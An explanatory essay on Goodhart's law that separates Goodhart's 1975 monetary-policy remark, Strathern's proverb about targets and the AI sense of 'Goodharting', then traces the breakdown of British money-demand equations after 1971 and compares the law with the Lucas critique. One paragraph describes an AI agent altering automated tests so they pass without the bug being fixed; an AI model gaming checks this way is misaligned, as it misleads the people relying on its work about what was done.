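# "Goodharting" in AI Research and Goodhart's Law in Monetary Policy

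## Three statements that share one name

Goodhart's law describes what happens to a number once people use it to steer something. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Most people now know it as a proverb about targets, from arguments over hospitals, schools or scientific citation counts. AI researchers use the name as a verb, saying that a system "Goodharts" when it earns a high score in a way that does not accomplish what its designers wanted.

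Writers often treat the three statements as one idea. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI systems that learn from a numerical reward, quotes Goodhart's wording and then gives the proverb as the same principle put "more simply". A footnote in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), however, says that people have stretched the original so far that it may no longer be clear what the term means. It is hard to judge whether the difference matters without a few clearly defined terms, and the example of a single school is enough to define them all.

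### A school judged by its test scores

Suppose an education authority wants the children in its schools to learn mathematics. Learning is the goal, the thing someone actually wants. It is hard to observe, because a child may understand fractions in March and forget them by June, or understand them well but freeze during a test. So the authority sets an annual test and uses each school's average score as a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the goal. "Measure" is a broader term that also covers numbers that don't stand in for anything else, such as the number of pupils on the roll when the authority wants to know about enrolment.

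Next the authority tells every school that its average must reach 70 out of 100. This required score is a target, meaning a stated level that someone is told or commits to reach on a measure, or a stated direction in which to move it, such as "do better than last year". The test existed before the requirement and could continue without it.

The authority presumably trusted the score because, in past years, the schools with higher scores had also been the schools whose pupils knew more mathematics when they moved on. This is a statistical regularity, meaning a relationship between quantities that has held in past data. Such a relationship can be real without being permanent. Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularities at issue are not flukes, but that they depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. For the school, those institutions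 include many practices that nobody thought to write down. Teachers first see the test paper on the day the children do, lessons cover topics that the test leaves out, and weak pupils sit the test along with everyone else. The old figures come from schools run in this way, so they are a poor guide to schools run differently.

Optimisation is a search among possible actions or outputs for those that score highest on a measure. A head teacher who tries several timetables and keeps the one that produces the best average mark is optimising, and so is a computer program that searches a million timetables for the same purpose. Neither needs a target score at which to stop. A school that must reach 70 and already stands at 74, by contrast, has a target but no particular reason to search.

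Manheim and Garrabrant's notation makes the separation exact. Let *s* be one way that a school year might go, including its timetable and hours of revision. Then *G*(*s*) is how much the children learn in that year, and *M*(*s*) is their average score. The authority does not know *G*(*s*), so it picks a threshold *c* and accepts only years in which *M*(*s*) ≥ *c*. Here *G* is the goal, *M* the proxy and *c* the target. The statistical regularity is the correlation between *M* and *G* over the years and schools that the authority has seen. To optimise is to look for an *s* that makes *M*(*s*) large. The definitions do not guarantee that *G*(*s*) will also be large. The correlation is the only reason to expect it, and the search may well end at an *s* unlike any that the authority has on record.

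A recent American case shows how far a proxy can diverge from a goal, though the proxy here is school grades rather than test scores. Palladium's *Mesa-Optimization is Destroying Education* (2026) cites a 2025 report on the University of California, San Diego, where roughly one in eight new students tested below high-school level in mathematics. Those placed in the lowest remedial track had an average high-school mathematics grade of A-minus.

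This figure shows that a proxy can be high when there is very little of the goal it stands for. It doesn't show whether grades have stopped tracking knowledge among all applicants, because the university picked out these students for their weak results. The placement test that revealed the problem with their grades is also a proxy, and nobody in the story observes learning directly.

### The word "target"

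The word "target" can mean a goal, as in "our target is numeracy", or a stated level of a measure, as in "our target is 70". Often the two are so close that the ambiguity does no harm. A household sets its thermostat to 20 degrees because it wants the room at about 20 degrees, so it matters little which of these we call the target. The distinction matters a great deal for the school, because it can reach 70 without achieving numeracy.

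*Some aspects of UK monetary policy* (1984), a lecture by the Governor of the Bank of England, uses separate words for a goal, a target set on a proxy, and a statistical regularity. The ultimate objectives were a stable currency and a strong, growing economy. Below these were targets for the monetary aggregates, which measure the total stock of money. The Governor warned that the link between those aggregates and national income in current prices was variable and uncertain.

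Other writers use "target" more loosely or for other purposes. In *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong focus on AI, a proxy fails once it becomes "the target of optimization pressure". Here the target is whatever the search is pushing upwards, whether or not anyone has stated a level for it. In *Goodhart's Curse*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "external target" to mean the formal description of human values that programmers tell an AI to follow. He carefully distinguishes this description from the values themselves because his concern is that it will contain mistakes. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, the financial writer Dan Davies allows that people can disagree about the scope of the word. He advises those who set targets to target the thing they care about rather than something they believe is related to it.

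From here on, "target" means only the stated level or direction of a measure, and "goal" means what someone ultimately wants, even where a source calls it a target. In these terms, Davies recommends setting the target on a measure of the goal itself, as central banks do when they commit to a rate of inflation. LessWrong's "target of optimization pressure" is a proxy being optimised, which may or may not have a target.

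### The three statements

In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper he reprinted as a chapter in 1984, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart's own statement describes the failure of a relationship. It does not contain the words "measure" or "target", or any word for a goal.

A classroom example from Manheim and Garrabrant fits the sentence closely. Pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on another. A teacher then trains the class in general test-taking skills. This changes one of the things the two scores had in common, so any remaining correlation has to come from other factors and is likely to be lower than before. The regularity has weakened because the teacher changed something that lay behind it. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this does not imply the pupils are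 worse off overall, so a relationship can collapse without damage to the goal.

The proverb, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", has a different subject, because it describes the failure of a measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, worded it this way in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, connects the proverb with examination performance. The proverb's condition is also more specific than Goodhart's "pressure", since someone must have turned the measure into a target.

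A measure is good or bad for a particular use, which the sentence doesn't specify. Suppose the authority had been using the scores to find out which schools taught well. After it announces the pass mark of 70, the schools below the line drill their pupils up to it, the schools above relax a little, and nearly every school averages 71 or 72. The scores are now useless for telling the schools apart, but the children in any particular school haven't necessarily learned less than they did the year before.

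The verb has no canonical statement, but an example shows how it is used. *The natural state is goodhart*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a conversation with a mentor who had agreed to snap her fingers at each helpful remark. Almost at once the writer felt a pull towards "extracting her snaps" and away from solving the problem, and called this Goodharting. No number of snaps was required, yet the writer had started to serve the proxy (snaps) at the expense of the goal (a solution). In this usage, the failure is in how well an agent serves the goal, where an agent is anyone or anything that acts, such as a schoolteacher or a piece of software.

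The software version is much the same. *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026), from the Brazilian magazine Exame, gives the example of a company that asks an AI agent to repair a faulty program and judges the repair by automatic tests. The agent may find that it can alter the tests so that they pass without the fault being fixed. Exame calls this reward hacking, a term related to Goodharting that describes an AI system gaining high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. A teacher who corrects the children's answer sheets after they have gone home manipulates the school's score in the same way.

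The core sense of "to Goodhart" is to raise a proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, but some writers use the verb for any loss that comes from optimising a proxy. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes four kinds of Goodhart effect, including losses that involve no trickery.

An inspector who wanted to know which of these things had happened in the authority's schools would need different evidence for each.

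| | What sets it off | What the inspector would compare |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's formulation | The authority relies on the link between scores and learning in order to control its schools | How closely scores followed learning across many schools, before and after |
| Strathern's formulation | The authority makes 70 the required score | How well the score served its use, such as telling schools apart, before and after |
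| Goodharting | A teacher, a school or a program acts to raise the score | Whether whatever raised the score also taught the children anything |

### One law or three claims

There is a good argument that the differences between these statements are too small to matter. A score is a good measure of learning only because a regularity connects the two, so the collapse of the regularity and the failure of the measure seem to be the same event. Setting a required score is a way of using the regularity for control. The regularity then collapses because teachers and pupils find ways to raise the score that bypass learning, which is what the verb describes. Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the law with a similar example. Students who know more are normally better able to pass exams, but a student with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises the score without improving understanding.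 On this view, Goodharting is the cause, and the other two statements describe its effect.

Davies disagrees, at least about the two older sentences. He thinks a lot was lost when "statistical regularity" became "measure" for the sake of an aphorism. He reads Goodhart's point as being about trying to make policy through proxies for the hidden internal states of a complex system, not as a general warning against targets.

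The school example gives some further reason for doubt. A correlation is measured over many cases, so a single act of Goodharting may barely affect it. If only one teacher across three hundred schools alters the answer sheets, that teacher has Goodharted, but the correlation between scores and learning across the authority will hardly change. Strathern's sentence has a different problem. Suppose the head teacher's best-scoring timetable is the one that cuts every topic the test omits. The school has then raised its proxy and done some harm to the goal, but nobody set a target, so the sentence's condition has not been met.

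These cases are invented, and a defender of the single law could reply that they are marginal, because one cheat is too few to matter and a head who chases marks has in effect set a target. The question is therefore whether one statement can be true while another is false in cases people care about, in monetary policy, public administration and the training of AI systems. If the three are always true or false together, they are one law, and a writer can use any of the wordings. Otherwise, they are three claims that each need their own evidence, and an equation that stops fitting a central bank's data doesn't prove that an AI system has stopped serving its users.

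## The British money equations and Goodhart's remark of 1975

One of the statistical regularities behind Goodhart's remark came from his own work. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) describes joining the Bank of England in 1968 and soon being asked to find out whether the British demand for money was predictable. A demand-for-money equation relates the amount of money that people and companies hold to their incomes, the price level and interest rates.

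In the Bank of England's *Does the money supply really matter?* (1973), the Deputy Governor explained why a central bank would want such an equation. People need bank balances to make payments, so they hold more money when they buy and sell more. Money in a current account earns little or no interest, so they hold less of it when other assets pay more. If both responses are steady, the Bank can choose a growth rate for the economy and a level of interest rates, then work out how fast money should grow as a result. Faster growth in money would be a warning that policy was looser than the Bank intended.

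In 1970, Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett reported a fairly stable relationship in which higher interest rates went with smaller holdings of money. If the relationship held, the Bank could hope to restrain the money stock by raising interest rates, without telling banks how much they could lend. Goodhart recalls that the Bank used his results as one argument for abolishing its direct controls on lending.

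The Bank published two main measures of money. M1, the narrow one, consisted of the private sector's sterling current accounts and the notes and coin held by the public. M3 added interest-paying deposit accounts, foreign-currency accounts and the public sector's deposits. The Bank preferred M3, and *Historical reasons for the focus on broad monetary aggregates* (Goodhart and Needham, 2018) traces this preference to banking habits. British banks let customers make payments from deposit accounts, which blurred the line between spending money and savings. Officials could also relate the growth of M3 to the other side of the banks' balance sheets, which showed lending to the government, to the private sector and abroad.

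### What the 1971 reform changed

For most of the 1960s the authorities had restrained credit with ceilings on each bank's lending to the private sector. *The 1981 Budget*, a historical chapter, lists the objections: ceilings froze lending at its level on an arbitrary date, favoured established customers over newer businesses, and gave banks little reason to compete. The clearing banks, the large banks that ran the payments system, also operated a cartel. They all paid depositors two percentage points below Bank Rate, the Bank of England's official interest rate, on deposit accounts, and left the market for large deposits to other banks.

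The Bank published its plan to end these arrangements, *Competition and Credit Control*, in May 1971 and put it into effect that September. The plan removed the ceilings, and the clearing banks gave up their interest-rate agreements. A single 12.5 per cent reserve ratio for all banks replaced the cash and liquidity ratios that had applied to the clearing banks. The Bank intended to restrain borrowing through the cost of credit. Needham (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control, 1971–73*, calls what followed one of the most intense periods of monetary chaos in recent British history. Broad money grew by 72 per cent before the authorities in effect abandoned the policy in December 1973.

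The equations gave little warning of this because, as Goodhart (2014) explains in *Competition and Credit Control*, they left out the gap between the rate that clearing banks charged for loans and the rate they paid on deposits. Under the cartel, that gap had stayed constant throughout the period of the data, so nobody could estimate its effect. In its paper to the Treasury, the Bank pointed out that Goodhart and Crockett had found no significant effect on M3 from imposing lending ceilings, and asked why removing them should have one. Goodhart now comments that this reasoning might have proved right if the cartel had survived.

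In February 1971, before the reform, he had warned colleagues that M3 in particular would be misleading afterwards, because money would move between bank deposits and other assets in "possibly large and very uncertain amounts" that meant little for the wider economy. He recommended concentrating on M1. The version that reached the Treasury made this advice much weaker and left out his suggestion that the Bank keep a power to cap the interest rates banks could offer on deposits.

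### The equation and its ten forecasts

In March 1972, six months into the new regime, the Bank published another study, which concluded that equations of this kind were accurate enough to be a useful guide for monetary policy. By April 1973 the Deputy Governor was admitting that the old relationships had not held. In 1974 Hacche, of the Bank's research section, measured the failure in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* by fitting new equations to the years before the reform and using them to predict what came after.

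Hacche began with the stock of money that people would like to hold in a given quarter, *M\**. This depends on real income *Y*, the price level *P* and an interest rate *r*:

ln *M\**ₜ = *a*₀ + *a*₁ ln *Y*ₜ + ln *P*ₜ + *a*₃ ln(1 + *r*ₜ)

The price term has no coefficient because Hacche assumed that if all prices doubled, people would eventually want twice as much money. They do not adjust at once, however. Each quarter they close a constant fraction, 1 − *γ*, of the gap between the money they have and the money they want. Combining the two assumptions gives an equation in quantities that the Bank could observe:

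ln *M*ₜ = *b*₀ + *b*₁ ln *Y*ₜ + (1 − *γ*) ln *P*ₜ + *b*₃ ln(1 + *r*ₜ) + *γ* ln *M*ₜ₋₁

Each *b* is the corresponding *a* multiplied by 1 − *γ*. Hacche estimated *γ* at 0.64 and *b*₁ at 0.16 for M3, using data from the fourth quarter of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971. The long-run response to income is therefore 0.16 divided by 0.36, or about 0.45. If real income rose by 3 per cent and prices by 5 per cent, with interest rates unchanged, M3 should eventually rise by a little over 6 per cent.

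Even within these years, the regularity was weaker than its reputation suggests. The estimated effect of income on M3 was not statistically significant, and neither were several coefficients in the equations for other measures. Hacche attributed this largely to his use of quarter-to-quarter changes instead of levels. An equation in levels produced more impressive statistics but often much worse forecasts.

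He then entered the actual figures for income, prices and interest rates for the ten quarters from the end of 1971 to the start of 1974, and compared the predicted money stock with the real one. He counted an error as significant if it was more than twice the equation's standard error, which measures the typical size of its errors in the original data. If an equation still held, errors that large should occur in about one quarter out of twenty.

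| | M1 | M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error in the original data | 1.35% | 0.95% |
| Quarters with money underpredicted, out of ten | 7 | 9 |
| Quarters with a significant error, out of ten | 2 | 8 |
| Actual growth, third quarter of 1971 to first quarter of 1974 | about 20% | about 75% |

All eight significant M3 errors were underpredictions, beginning in the first quarter of the test. The test was lenient because Hacche used the actual money stock from the previous quarter for each prediction, so errors could not accumulate.

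He also ran separate equations for companies and households. The company equation underpredicted in nine quarters, and its error in the third quarter of 1973 was over 11 per cent, more than five times its standard error. The household equation did well until early 1973, with only one significant error in six quarters, and then deteriorated badly.

### Why the forecasts failed

Hacche allowed that the equations might have omitted something important from the start, or that the coefficients might be inaccurate, but he thought a change in the banks' behaviour was the more likely explanation. Once the cartel had gone, the clearing banks bid for wholesale deposits, the large sums that companies and financial institutions place at market rates. They also began to issue certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for fixed-term bank deposits. Both count towards M3 but not M1. A company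 that had lent its spare cash to local authorities could now get a competitive rate from its bank, and M3 rose when it moved the cash there.

The pattern of errors fits this account well. The equation for M1, which contains no interest-bearing deposits, held up best overall. The equation for companies failed badly, and they were the most likely customers for wholesale deposits. Certificates of deposit held outside the banking system grew from about £420 million in the third quarter of 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972. M3 also rose sharply relative to spending while interest rates were rising, when one would expect it to fall unless money itself had begun to pay a better return. Hacche found a precedent in Canada, where a 1967 law had ended a similar cartel and the money stock had behaved in much the same way over the next two years.

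M3 also grew because companies could profit by borrowing from banks and depositing the money back. Overdraft rates followed the banks' base rates, which moved slowly, while the rates banks paid for large deposits followed the market. When market rates jumped, a company with a good credit rating could earn more on a deposit than it paid on its overdraft. Each pound borrowed and redeposited added a pound to both bank lending and M3 without being spent on anything. The Deputy Governor cited an estimate from Barclays Bank that this "merry-go-round" might have added some £600 million, over 2 per cent of M3. Goodhart points out that the Bank's calls for "special deposits" made this worse, because banks that had to lodge them with the Bank were left short of money and bid still harder for new funds.

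To test his explanation, Hacche added the interest rate on money itself to the equation. The ordinary deposit rates he tried had no clear effect, so he constructed a rate that was zero until the reform and equal to the rate on three-month certificates of deposit afterwards. He then refitted the equation to data running to the end of 1972. Without the new rate, the coefficient on the previous quarter's money in the M3 equation rose above one, which implausibly implies that any disturbance to money holdings would grow for ever. With the new rate, that coefficient fell to 0.82, and the rate itself had a significant positive effect. Over the next five quarters, the M3 equation's predictions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and only one of the errors was significant.

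This is reasonable support for the explanation, but it is weaker than it looks because a variable that is zero before September 1971 and positive afterwards will pick up anything else that changed at the same time. Hacche tried four versions and chose one partly because it forecast well, so the forecasts are not a fully independent check. He also acknowledged that he had only five quarters of the new regime to fit, that certificates had carried a tax advantage until the 1973 Budget, and that the other coefficients had shifted in ways the new rate did not explain. He concluded that nobody should count on the demand for money staying stable when the rules for banks change.

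Some economists rejected the idea that the demand for money had shifted. Michael Artis and Mervyn Lewis argued in 1974 that the authorities had created more money than people wanted to hold, so an equation for how much people wanted was bound to mispredict how much they held. Hacche replied that a general excess of money should have appeared in M1 and in household deposits during 1972, and it had not. He also asked why companies with too much money would have kept borrowing so heavily from their banks. The Bank set interest rates and did not directly fix the quantity of money, so it was hard to see where the excess could have come from.

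The dispute continued because inflation rose to more than 25 per cent in 1975, after the surge in M3. British monetarists, who held that growth in money drives inflation, took this to confirm that broad money was the measure to watch. On their reading, M3 could fail to follow the old equation and still carry useful information about prices, although that would not make Hacche's equation any more reliable.

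### The Sydney conference and the sentence

In July 1975 the Reserve Bank of Australia held a conference on monetary economics in Sydney and invited three overseas visitors, Goodhart and the American economists James Tobin and Richard Cooper. The published volumes contain two papers by Goodhart, *Monetary Relationships: A View from Threadneedle Street* (the Bank of England's address) and *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*.

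Later writers disagree on which paper contains the sentence. Young (2025), in *Goodhart's Law or duck shoving*, a blog post about hospital waiting lists, cites *Monetary Relationships*. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, settles the matter in the bibliography of its own research, where it notes that *Problems of Monetary Management* contains the first reference to what became known as Goodhart's law. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) also traces the law to that paper, citing page 96 of the 1984 reprint, and Goodhart's memoir gives the same page.

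Goodhart himself places the remark at the 1975 conference, and 1975 is now the usual date. The Reserve Bank's list, however, gives 1976 as the year of publication and describes the contents as revised versions of seven conference papers, plus two additional papers that it does not identify. Goodhart's paper appeared again in 1981 and 1984.

The wording also circulates in two versions. In Goodhart's memoir, a regularity "will collapse" whenever a government tries to use it for control, and *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* gives nearly the same words. The better-known version, in which any observed regularity "will tend to collapse" once pressure is placed on it, appears in Steele and in the abstract of Goodhart's own article on the euro (2006). This version is milder, because a tendency allows for exceptions. The memoir's version is probably a paraphrase, since Young quotes a 2003 study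 of the law by the economists Chrystal and Mizen, according to which the original sentence opens with the words "Ignoring Goodhart's Law".

The law is an aside in that opening, and Goodhart remembers it as a jocular footnote. The paper's serious subject was the failure of the money equations. *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s* (Needham, 2011), a set of lecture slides based on archival research, quotes a passage saying that the monetarist case "rests largely on the stability, and predictability, of the demand-for-money function", and that later experience had revealed a weakness there.

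Goodhart had noticed that money equations went wrong in most developed countries, not just Britain, between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. The memoir reports this as an impression, with no count of countries. If the pattern holds, it is the main reason to suspect that official attention itself contributed to the failures.

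### Did a target break M3?

Britain had not published a target for money growth when Goodhart made his remark in 1975, but in the usual account the authorities set a target for M3, which then became unreliable. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) summed up the law as the principle that a statistic gives true readings when used to observe but false ones when used to control, and named sterling M3 as the prime example. More recently, Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* placed the remark in a discussion of "the new-fangled doctrine of monetary targeting". The doctrine was topical in 1975 because the German central bank had begun publishing targets for money growth in 1974 and the American one was following.

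*The long road to 1981*, an archival history of British money supply targets, describes years of official reluctance to adopt them. In 1969 the Chancellor, Roy Jenkins, told the International Monetary Fund that he would keep domestic credit expansion within £400 million over the year. That measure excludes money arriving from abroad, so it was not a target for M3. In October 1970 Treasury officials listed objections to a money supply target even for internal use, including that they did not know the best rate of growth. Two years later, with M3 rising fast, a minister still warned the Chancellor against publishing targets that the public might see him miss.

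In July 1976, during a crisis over the value of the pound, the Chancellor, Denis Healey, gave the first public figure for money growth. He announced that money should grow by about 12 per cent in 1976/77, which the same history describes as closer to a forecast or guideline than a target. In December, as Britain concluded talks on a loan from the International Monetary Fund, he gave a range of 9 to 13 per cent for £M3, the sterling part of M3. Both announcements came a year or more after Goodhart's remark in Sydney and nearly five years after the M3 equation began to fail.

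The authorities' private aims are harder to date. Needham argues that the 1971 reform was a piece of "practical monetarism", and that around this time M3 went from being an "indicator", a number that officials watched, to an "intermediate variable", a number that they hoped to influence on the way to their real goals. *The long road to 1981* says that the authorities cared little about any form of monetary control before 1975. Goodhart recalls that the Bank used the money equation to argue for the reform, which supports Needham's account of the Bank. Ministers' reluctance to raise interest rates fits better with *The long road to 1981*.

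By November 1973 slower monetary growth was an explicit aim, and the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, wanted to achieve it without higher interest rates. The resulting scheme, nicknamed the "corset", penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly. Its prime objective, according to a Bank paper that Needham quotes, was to contain the growth of M3. This is a target in the sense used here, since it states a direction for a measure. By November 1973 Hacche's M3 equation had already been making significant errors for two years. Its error was smallest in the first quarter of 1974, when the corset had just begun to operate, but that quarter was also unusual because much of British industry was on short-time working.

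Officials were still arguing about the principle of a monetary target when Goodhart went to Sydney. In a paper quoted by Needham, who dates it to July 1975, Kit McMahon, a director of the Bank, hoped first to persuade the Treasury privately that money growth should be kept down. A public target might follow, and would put "a tighter rope around the Chancellor's neck" on public spending. *The long road to 1981* places this remark a few months later. On either date, the appeal of a target had little to do with a reliable equation. A Bank paper of September 1977, when the targets were already public, conceded that there was no obvious single equation for the demand for M3.

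The dates therefore rule out a published target as the cause of the breakdown, and they count heavily against a firm private one. Goodhart's sentence fits the dates better than the usual story does, because it mentions only pressure "for control purposes". The Bank had relied on the money equation when it argued that interest rates could replace lending ceilings. In that sense an attempt at control did precede the collapse, and the equation helped persuade officials to abolish the conditions under which it had held. But the banks were responding to the end of the cartel and the ceilings, and they would presumably have bid for deposits in the same way if nobody at the Bank had estimated an equation. In February 1971, before the reform had begun, Goodhart warned that the structural change would make M3 misleading, which supports this explanation.

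The evidence also doesn't show anyone faking a number. The merry-go-round comes closest, since it raised M3 with no matching rise in real activity, but the companies involved wanted to profit from the interest rates and had no reason to care about M3. The banks wanted a larger share of the market. Ministers found the figures embarrassing, and in early 1973 one advised Treasury officials to play down the importance of M3 and emphasise how erratic it was.

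The usual story fits a later episode better. After 1979 the Conservative government made a published target for £M3 central to its economic strategy. When the authorities removed the corset, a control on bank deposits, in June 1980, lending that it had pushed outside the banks returned to their books. £M3 jumped by nearly 5 per cent in a month, more than double what Goodhart and his colleagues had predicted. Here the control had distorted a measure that carried a public target, but this episode came five years after the remark it is often taken to explain.

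## What Goodhart's formulation claims, and how far it holds

The British figures show one regularity failing at about the time officials began to rely on it. Goodhart's sentence starts with "any", so it covers far more than M3, but he never defined several of the words that determine how much more.

### The words of the sentence

The word "observed" limits the claim to relationships found in past data, which excludes definitions and accounting identities. For example, M3 always equals the sum of the cash and deposits that make it up, however closely officials watch it.

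"Collapse" is harder to define. An economist might use the word when a correlation disappears, when a relationship survives with different coefficients, or when forecast errors become much larger than before. Hacche's M3 equation failed in the last way, but a version that included a new interest rate gave tolerable forecasts for five quarters, so even the case behind the remark may not have been a complete collapse. Goodhart also made the point much more mildly in a passage that Steele quotes, where he explains that past relationships depended on the aims of policy at the time, so that after a change of policy there would be "no guarantee of their exact continuation in the future". An economist can accept this and still expect most relationships to last.

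The words "will tend to" make Goodhart's claim hard to refute. If he had written that any regularity "will collapse", a single regularity that survived would disprove it. To disprove a tendency, a critic would have to show that regularities used for control fail no more often than those policymakers leave alone.

Goodhart speaks of pressure placed on the regularity "for control purposes". Officials apply this pressure when they change one quantity because they expect another to follow, but not when they merely watch M3. They can do so by publishing a target, but a central bank can also use an equation to choose its interest rate without committing itself to any figure for money.

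Goodhart also does not say how much pressure it takes to make a statistical regularity collapse. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia research paper, argues that small policy changes may leave relationships intact because people find it hard to change their habits. A series of small changes can still eventually give people reason to respond. A long-established rule, such as the gold standard, is less likely to cause a major shift than a new one.

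Goodhart's sentence leaves out much of what people now associate with the law. He does not say that measures are bad, that anyone cheats, or that the authorities hit their target. A regularity can fail even when the data are good and everyone is honest, as a small invented example shows.

### A toy economy

Imagine an economy in which people always hold money equal to half their yearly income. Income is 100, so they hold 50. The central bank counts the money every week but learns income only a year later. In the meantime it estimates income by doubling the money figure, and for many years this works.

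Then banks start paying interest on deposits. This makes money more attractive to hold, so people keep 60 on the same income of 100. The central bank, which estimates income by doubling the money figure, concludes that income is 120. The relationship between money and income has failed, even though the money figure is accurate, nobody has hidden or relabelled a deposit, and depositors are better off.

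The mistake causes harm only when the central bank acts on it. Suppose the bank wants income to be 100, believes it is 120, and therefore forces money back down to 50. If people still want to hold 60 per cent of their income as money, income must fall to about 83 before they are content to hold only 50. The central bank then causes a recession by meeting its money target.

This economy still has a regularity, since money is now 0.6 of income, and the central bank could use the new ratio once it noticed the change. But that works only if the ratio stabilizes. If banks keep changing what they pay, people might hold 55 one year and 70 the next on the same income, and no fixed multiplier will relate money to income.

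Economists often describe the same change in terms of velocity, which is income divided by the stock of money. Here velocity falls from 2 to about 1.67. A version of the law appears in a study of Japanese data by Takeda and Ueda: the better the control over a particular measure of money, the more unstable its velocity will be. This is a stronger claim than the 1975 sentence, which doesn't tie the amount of damage to how well the control works.

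The example doesn't specify why the banks began to pay interest. If the central bank had allowed them to do so as part of a plan to guide policy by the money figure, this would be a case of what Goodhart described. The data on money and income would look identical if a foreign competitor had opened branches and forced the banks to pay interest, but the change in the ratio would then have had nothing to do with control.

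### The Lucas critique

A remark about failing equations doesn't explain why they should fail. The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), gave a reason, in a paper aimed at the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. He wrote the typical model as

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ)

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* contains the things that policy controls, such as tax rates, and *ε* is random disturbance. The numbers in *θ* describe how strongly people respond, such as how much of an extra pound of income they spend. Economists estimated *θ* from past data, then compared the model's results for different paths of *x*. The comparison is valid only if *θ* stays the same when *x* follows a new path.

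Lucas argued that it generally won't. The equations in *F* summarise decisions by households and companies about spending, investment and prices. These decisions depend on what people expect to happen to incomes, prices and taxes, and sensible expectations depend on how the government behaves. When the government adopts a different policy and people understand it, they revise their expectations and make different choices in the same circumstances. The old *θ* described their choices under the old policy, so it no longer applies.

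Lucas's simplest example was household spending. Suppose people base their spending on their long-run income, and their incomes have fluctuated a good deal in the past. They have learned to treat any rise as partly temporary, so an equation fitted to their behaviour will show spending responding slowly to income. If the government now announces a permanent supplement to everyone's income, people can raise their spending at once, while the equation predicts a gradual increase. The forecast eventually catches up if the supplement is constant, but Lucas showed that it never does if the supplement grows steadily.

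The error can be large. An investment tax credit lowers the price companies pay for new equipment, and the best estimates of its effect had treated each credit as permanent. A temporary credit gives companies an additional reason to buy now, because equipment will be more expensive when the credit ends. Assuming a 14 per cent cost of capital and equipment that loses 15 per cent of its value a year, Lucas calculated that switching on a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise the stock of equipment companies want by about seven times as much as a permanent credit of the same size. For a credit that was off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. He offered these as rough magnitudes and expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce them.

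His third example was the trade-off between inflation and output, which many governments in the 1960s thought they could exploit. A seller who sees the price of her own goods rise cannot tell at first whether demand for them has grown or whether all prices are going up. She produces a little more in case it is the former. Across the economy, then, output exceeds its trend by an amount proportional to the gap between actual and expected inflation:

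output − trend = *b* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation has averaged 2 per cent for years and everyone expects 2 per cent. Output will be higher in a year of 4 per cent inflation and lower in a year of zero inflation, so an economist who plots the figures will find an apparently dependable trade-off. A government that uses it to justify permanent inflation of 4 per cent gains nothing lasting, because people come to expect 4 per cent and inflation no longer exceeds what they expect. In Lucas's model, *b* also shrinks if the general price level becomes more volatile, because sellers have more reason to attribute a price rise to inflation.

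Lucas agreed that forecasters, who constantly refitted their equations and adjusted them in the light of recent errors, predicted the next few quarters well. He also thought that economists could predict the effects of a new policy if it was a stable rule that people understood, because they could then work out how people would respond to it. They could not do this for an unannounced series of improvised decisions. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will react "must take the latter into their confidence".

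Lucas allows a remedy that Goodhart's sentence does not offer, which is to build people's reactions into the forecasts. For this reason, Steele calls Goodhart's law the more pessimistic of the two. Goodhart's sentence also says that the relationship tends to collapse, whereas on Lucas's account it changes systematically and can change in the policy's favour, as when a temporary tax credit turns out to be several times more powerful than the estimates implied.

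The British money equations fit Lucas's argument only loosely. Interest rates on deposits began to behave differently in 1971, and companies changed how they managed their cash in response. But they moved their money because banks were offering better terms at the time. Expectations about future policy, which are central to Lucas's examples, had little influence on their decisions.

### Goodhart's own assessment

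Goodhart gave his view of the law in an entry for the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking* that was in circulation by 2018. The second edition, published in 2025, also has an entry by him on the law. In the earlier text he describes the 1975 remark as a humorous, throwaway line that, unlike Lucas's critique, rested on no deeper analysis, "just some limited empirical observation". He had never expected others to use it regularly, let alone seriously. He made the same complaint more ruefully in an interview for the book *Tickbox*. Radix's *Big data*, an article by the book's author, quotes him as saying that he is better known for that line than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

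Goodhart suggests that the law spread because it seemed simpler than Lucas's argument, and that others turned it into a serious part of social science. As an example, he cites Chrystal and Mizen's 2003 study of the law's origins, meaning and implications for monetary policy. The study appeared in *Central Banking, Monetary Theory and Practice*, a volume of essays in his honour.

Goodhart nevertheless claims that the law contains the core of Lucas's critique and is "rather more general". In Lucas's account, the government changes its policy and the public responds. Goodhart adds that the authorities may respond too. Once they have set a target, they often want to show that they have met it, so they may alter their own conduct, or decline to intervene when they see the people they regulate manipulating the result.

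Suppose officials in the toy economy have promised to hold money at 50 and find it at 60. They could let the banks rename 10 of deposits as savings certificates, which do not count as money, and announce that they have kept their promise, though nobody's wealth or spending would have changed. Lucas's argument would not predict this, because the government in it is not trying to look successful.

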